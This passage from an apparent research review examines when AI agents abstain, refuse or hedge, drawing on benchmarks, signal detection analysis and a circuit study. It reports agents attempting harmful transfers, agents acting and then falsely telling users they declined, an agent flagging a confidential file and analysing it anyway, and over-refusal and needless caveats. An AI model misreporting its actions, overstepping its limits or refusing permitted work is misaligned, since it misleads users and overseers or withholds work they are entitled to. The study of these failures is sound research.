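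The scoring choice matters even more for judging how dangerous the failures are. Only operational tasks can produce silent inaction, so such inaction must account for about 36% of the operational runs that called for abstention. Agents abstained properly in another 58.5%, which implies that they took the action they should have withheld in only about 6%. Some of the silent agents may have failed to find the right tool rather than chosen not to act. By contrast, in about 38% of the information tasks that called for abstention, the agent delivered its report without warning the user of the problem.

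Some of the harmful actions were serious. Three models tried to send $5 million from a personal account when asked, and failed only because the account held less than $5,000. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent acted and then told the user it had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten operational runs.

### Knowing when to abstain and doing it

An agent may fail to abstain because it can't recognise the problem, or because it recognises the problem and continues anyway. In scenarios where the problem emerged during the work, the evidence had already appeared in a tool's output in 74% of the failed runs.

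Liu and colleagues separate the two explanations with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. It uses two rates: how often a model abstains when it should (H) and how often it abstains when it should act (F). It then computes

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of task better. A higher c means it needs more evidence before it abstains. The rates in this table follow from the published values of d′ and c.

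| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should act | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 21% | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 9% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56% | 13% | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 8% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% | 5% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 6% | 2.06 | 0.56 |

GPT-5.5 distinguishes the tasks better than GPT-5.4 but abstains less often when it should, because its threshold for abstaining, c, is higher. With GPT-5.4's threshold, it would abstain on about 78% of the tasks that call for it, but would also abstain wrongly on 15% instead of 9%. DeepSeek's newer model barely improved at telling the tasks apart and mostly became more inclined to act. Liu and colleagues write that training which rewards action would produce this pattern, but they can't confirm this explanation because they had no access to DeepSeek's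 training.

Changing the instructions can bring out some of a model's unused ability to abstain when it should. Liu and colleagues added one sentence to Gemini 3 Flash's system prompt, saying it could ask or decline if something was unclear. Its correct abstentions rose from 44% to 66%, while its correct actions fell only from 92% to 87%. A stricter policy, written with the benchmark's scenarios in mind, raised correct abstentions to 75%. The same policy made Claude Opus 4.7 too cautious. Its correct abstentions rose from 79% to 93%, but its correct actions fell from 76% to 56% and its paired score by eight points.

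### Inside the decision to abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the same gap inside ten smaller models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues identified the tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and computed

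margin = highest logit among all other tokens − highest logit among abstention tokens

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model did next.

The margin tends to be higher for questions that have an answer. If one answerable and one unanswerable question are drawn at random, the answerable one has the higher margin 81% of the time on average. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma.

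To find where the decision forms, Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each internal part of the transformer raises or lowers the margin, which is possible because the parts' outputs are added together. They attached an adjustable gate to every part and, without changing the model itself, trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied a steady pressure to open all the gates, and separately a pressure to close them. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the closing pressure count as promoting commitment, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite the opening pressure count as promoting abstention. The other parts have little effect on the decision.

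The parts that influence whether a model commits or abstains make up a median of 5.2% of each model. Nguyen and colleagues report that the parts promoting commitment act in earlier layers, and that those promoting abstention act later and often fail to reverse the decision. This resembles an agent that notices a problem but continues.

However, the labels may be misleading. Training closes the gate of a part that raises the margin more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. A part can therefore be labelled as promoting abstention because it pushes towards abstaining on the wrong questions. That would explain why amplifying these parts, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced answers to unanswerable questions.

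Another result is better evidence that models have information about when to abstain that they don't use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a model should abstain, using the activity of the parts they had identified. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks it hadn't seen. It also cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so the models had been abstaining on many questions they should have answered. All ten models had already been instruction-tuned, and we can't tell from this result which stage of training caused the false abstentions or the failures to abstain.

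### Caveats without restraint

Hedging in released models is harder to judge, because a model can hedge an answer it should have withheld. *Wrong with Confidence* found that three quarters of wrong answers carried no hedge, which suggests too little hedging on factual questions. Models add caveats freely in other settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to 64% of the dual-use protein requests with partial answers that carried caveats or omitted something. Weidener and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in eight other models. Only 32% of the nine models' partial answers cited a safety concern, so many of the caveats may have been unrelated to danger.

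Agents can also voice a concern and then ignore it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.4 remarked that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analysed it for the user anyway. Someone counting hedges would record the remark as caution, although it did nothing to protect the file.

### Tracing behaviour to the reward model

A low rate of refusal or abstention in a released model isn't enough to show that a reward model caused it. One reason is that the model may not have made the decision. On OR-Bench's hardest prompts, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 before it could finish a response, and Opus 5 itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the model's apparent over-refusal. A filter may also explain Claude's protein-design results, since 99.8% of the refusals cited a general safety policy in much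 the same way. If so, the jump between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could reflect a stricter filter rather than a change in training.

How often a model refuses or abstains also depends on its system prompt and the software it runs in. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on a subset of their requests. Refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points for the three models from other providers. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 to different agent software, its correct abstentions rose from 79% to 92%, although the company serving the model also changed.

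Even a change in the model's own parameters could come from any of several training stages. Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A model can learn to refuse from the examples alone. Weidener and colleagues cite research that found a strong correlation between the kinds of refusal in post-training data and how the deployed models behaved. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can also remove abstentions without a learned reward model, as Shi and colleagues showed with competition mathematics.

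Comparisons within a training process come closer to identifying the cause. Zhou and colleagues counted certainty markers before and after RLHF in models that people actually used, but they isolated RLHF's effect in only one model family. Xu and colleagues compared RLHF with RLKF, starting both runs from the same model, so their results are good evidence that a reward model's training data can change how often a policy abstains. However, they used arithmetic questions and a small model. Leng and colleagues compared two reward models on the same prompts, which provides similarly useful evidence about stated confidence. Han and colleagues varied the weight of one learned reward in chatbots with real users, but they didn't report refusal rates.

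Researchers could extend these comparisons to open models with the software library that accompanies Lambert's book, which compares model outputs at different stages of post-training. Running harmful, harmless and unanswerable prompts through each stage would show when refusals and abstentions become rarer. To isolate the reward model's effect, a developer would then have to repeat the preference stage with the same prompts and starting model, changing only how the reward model scores these behaviours.
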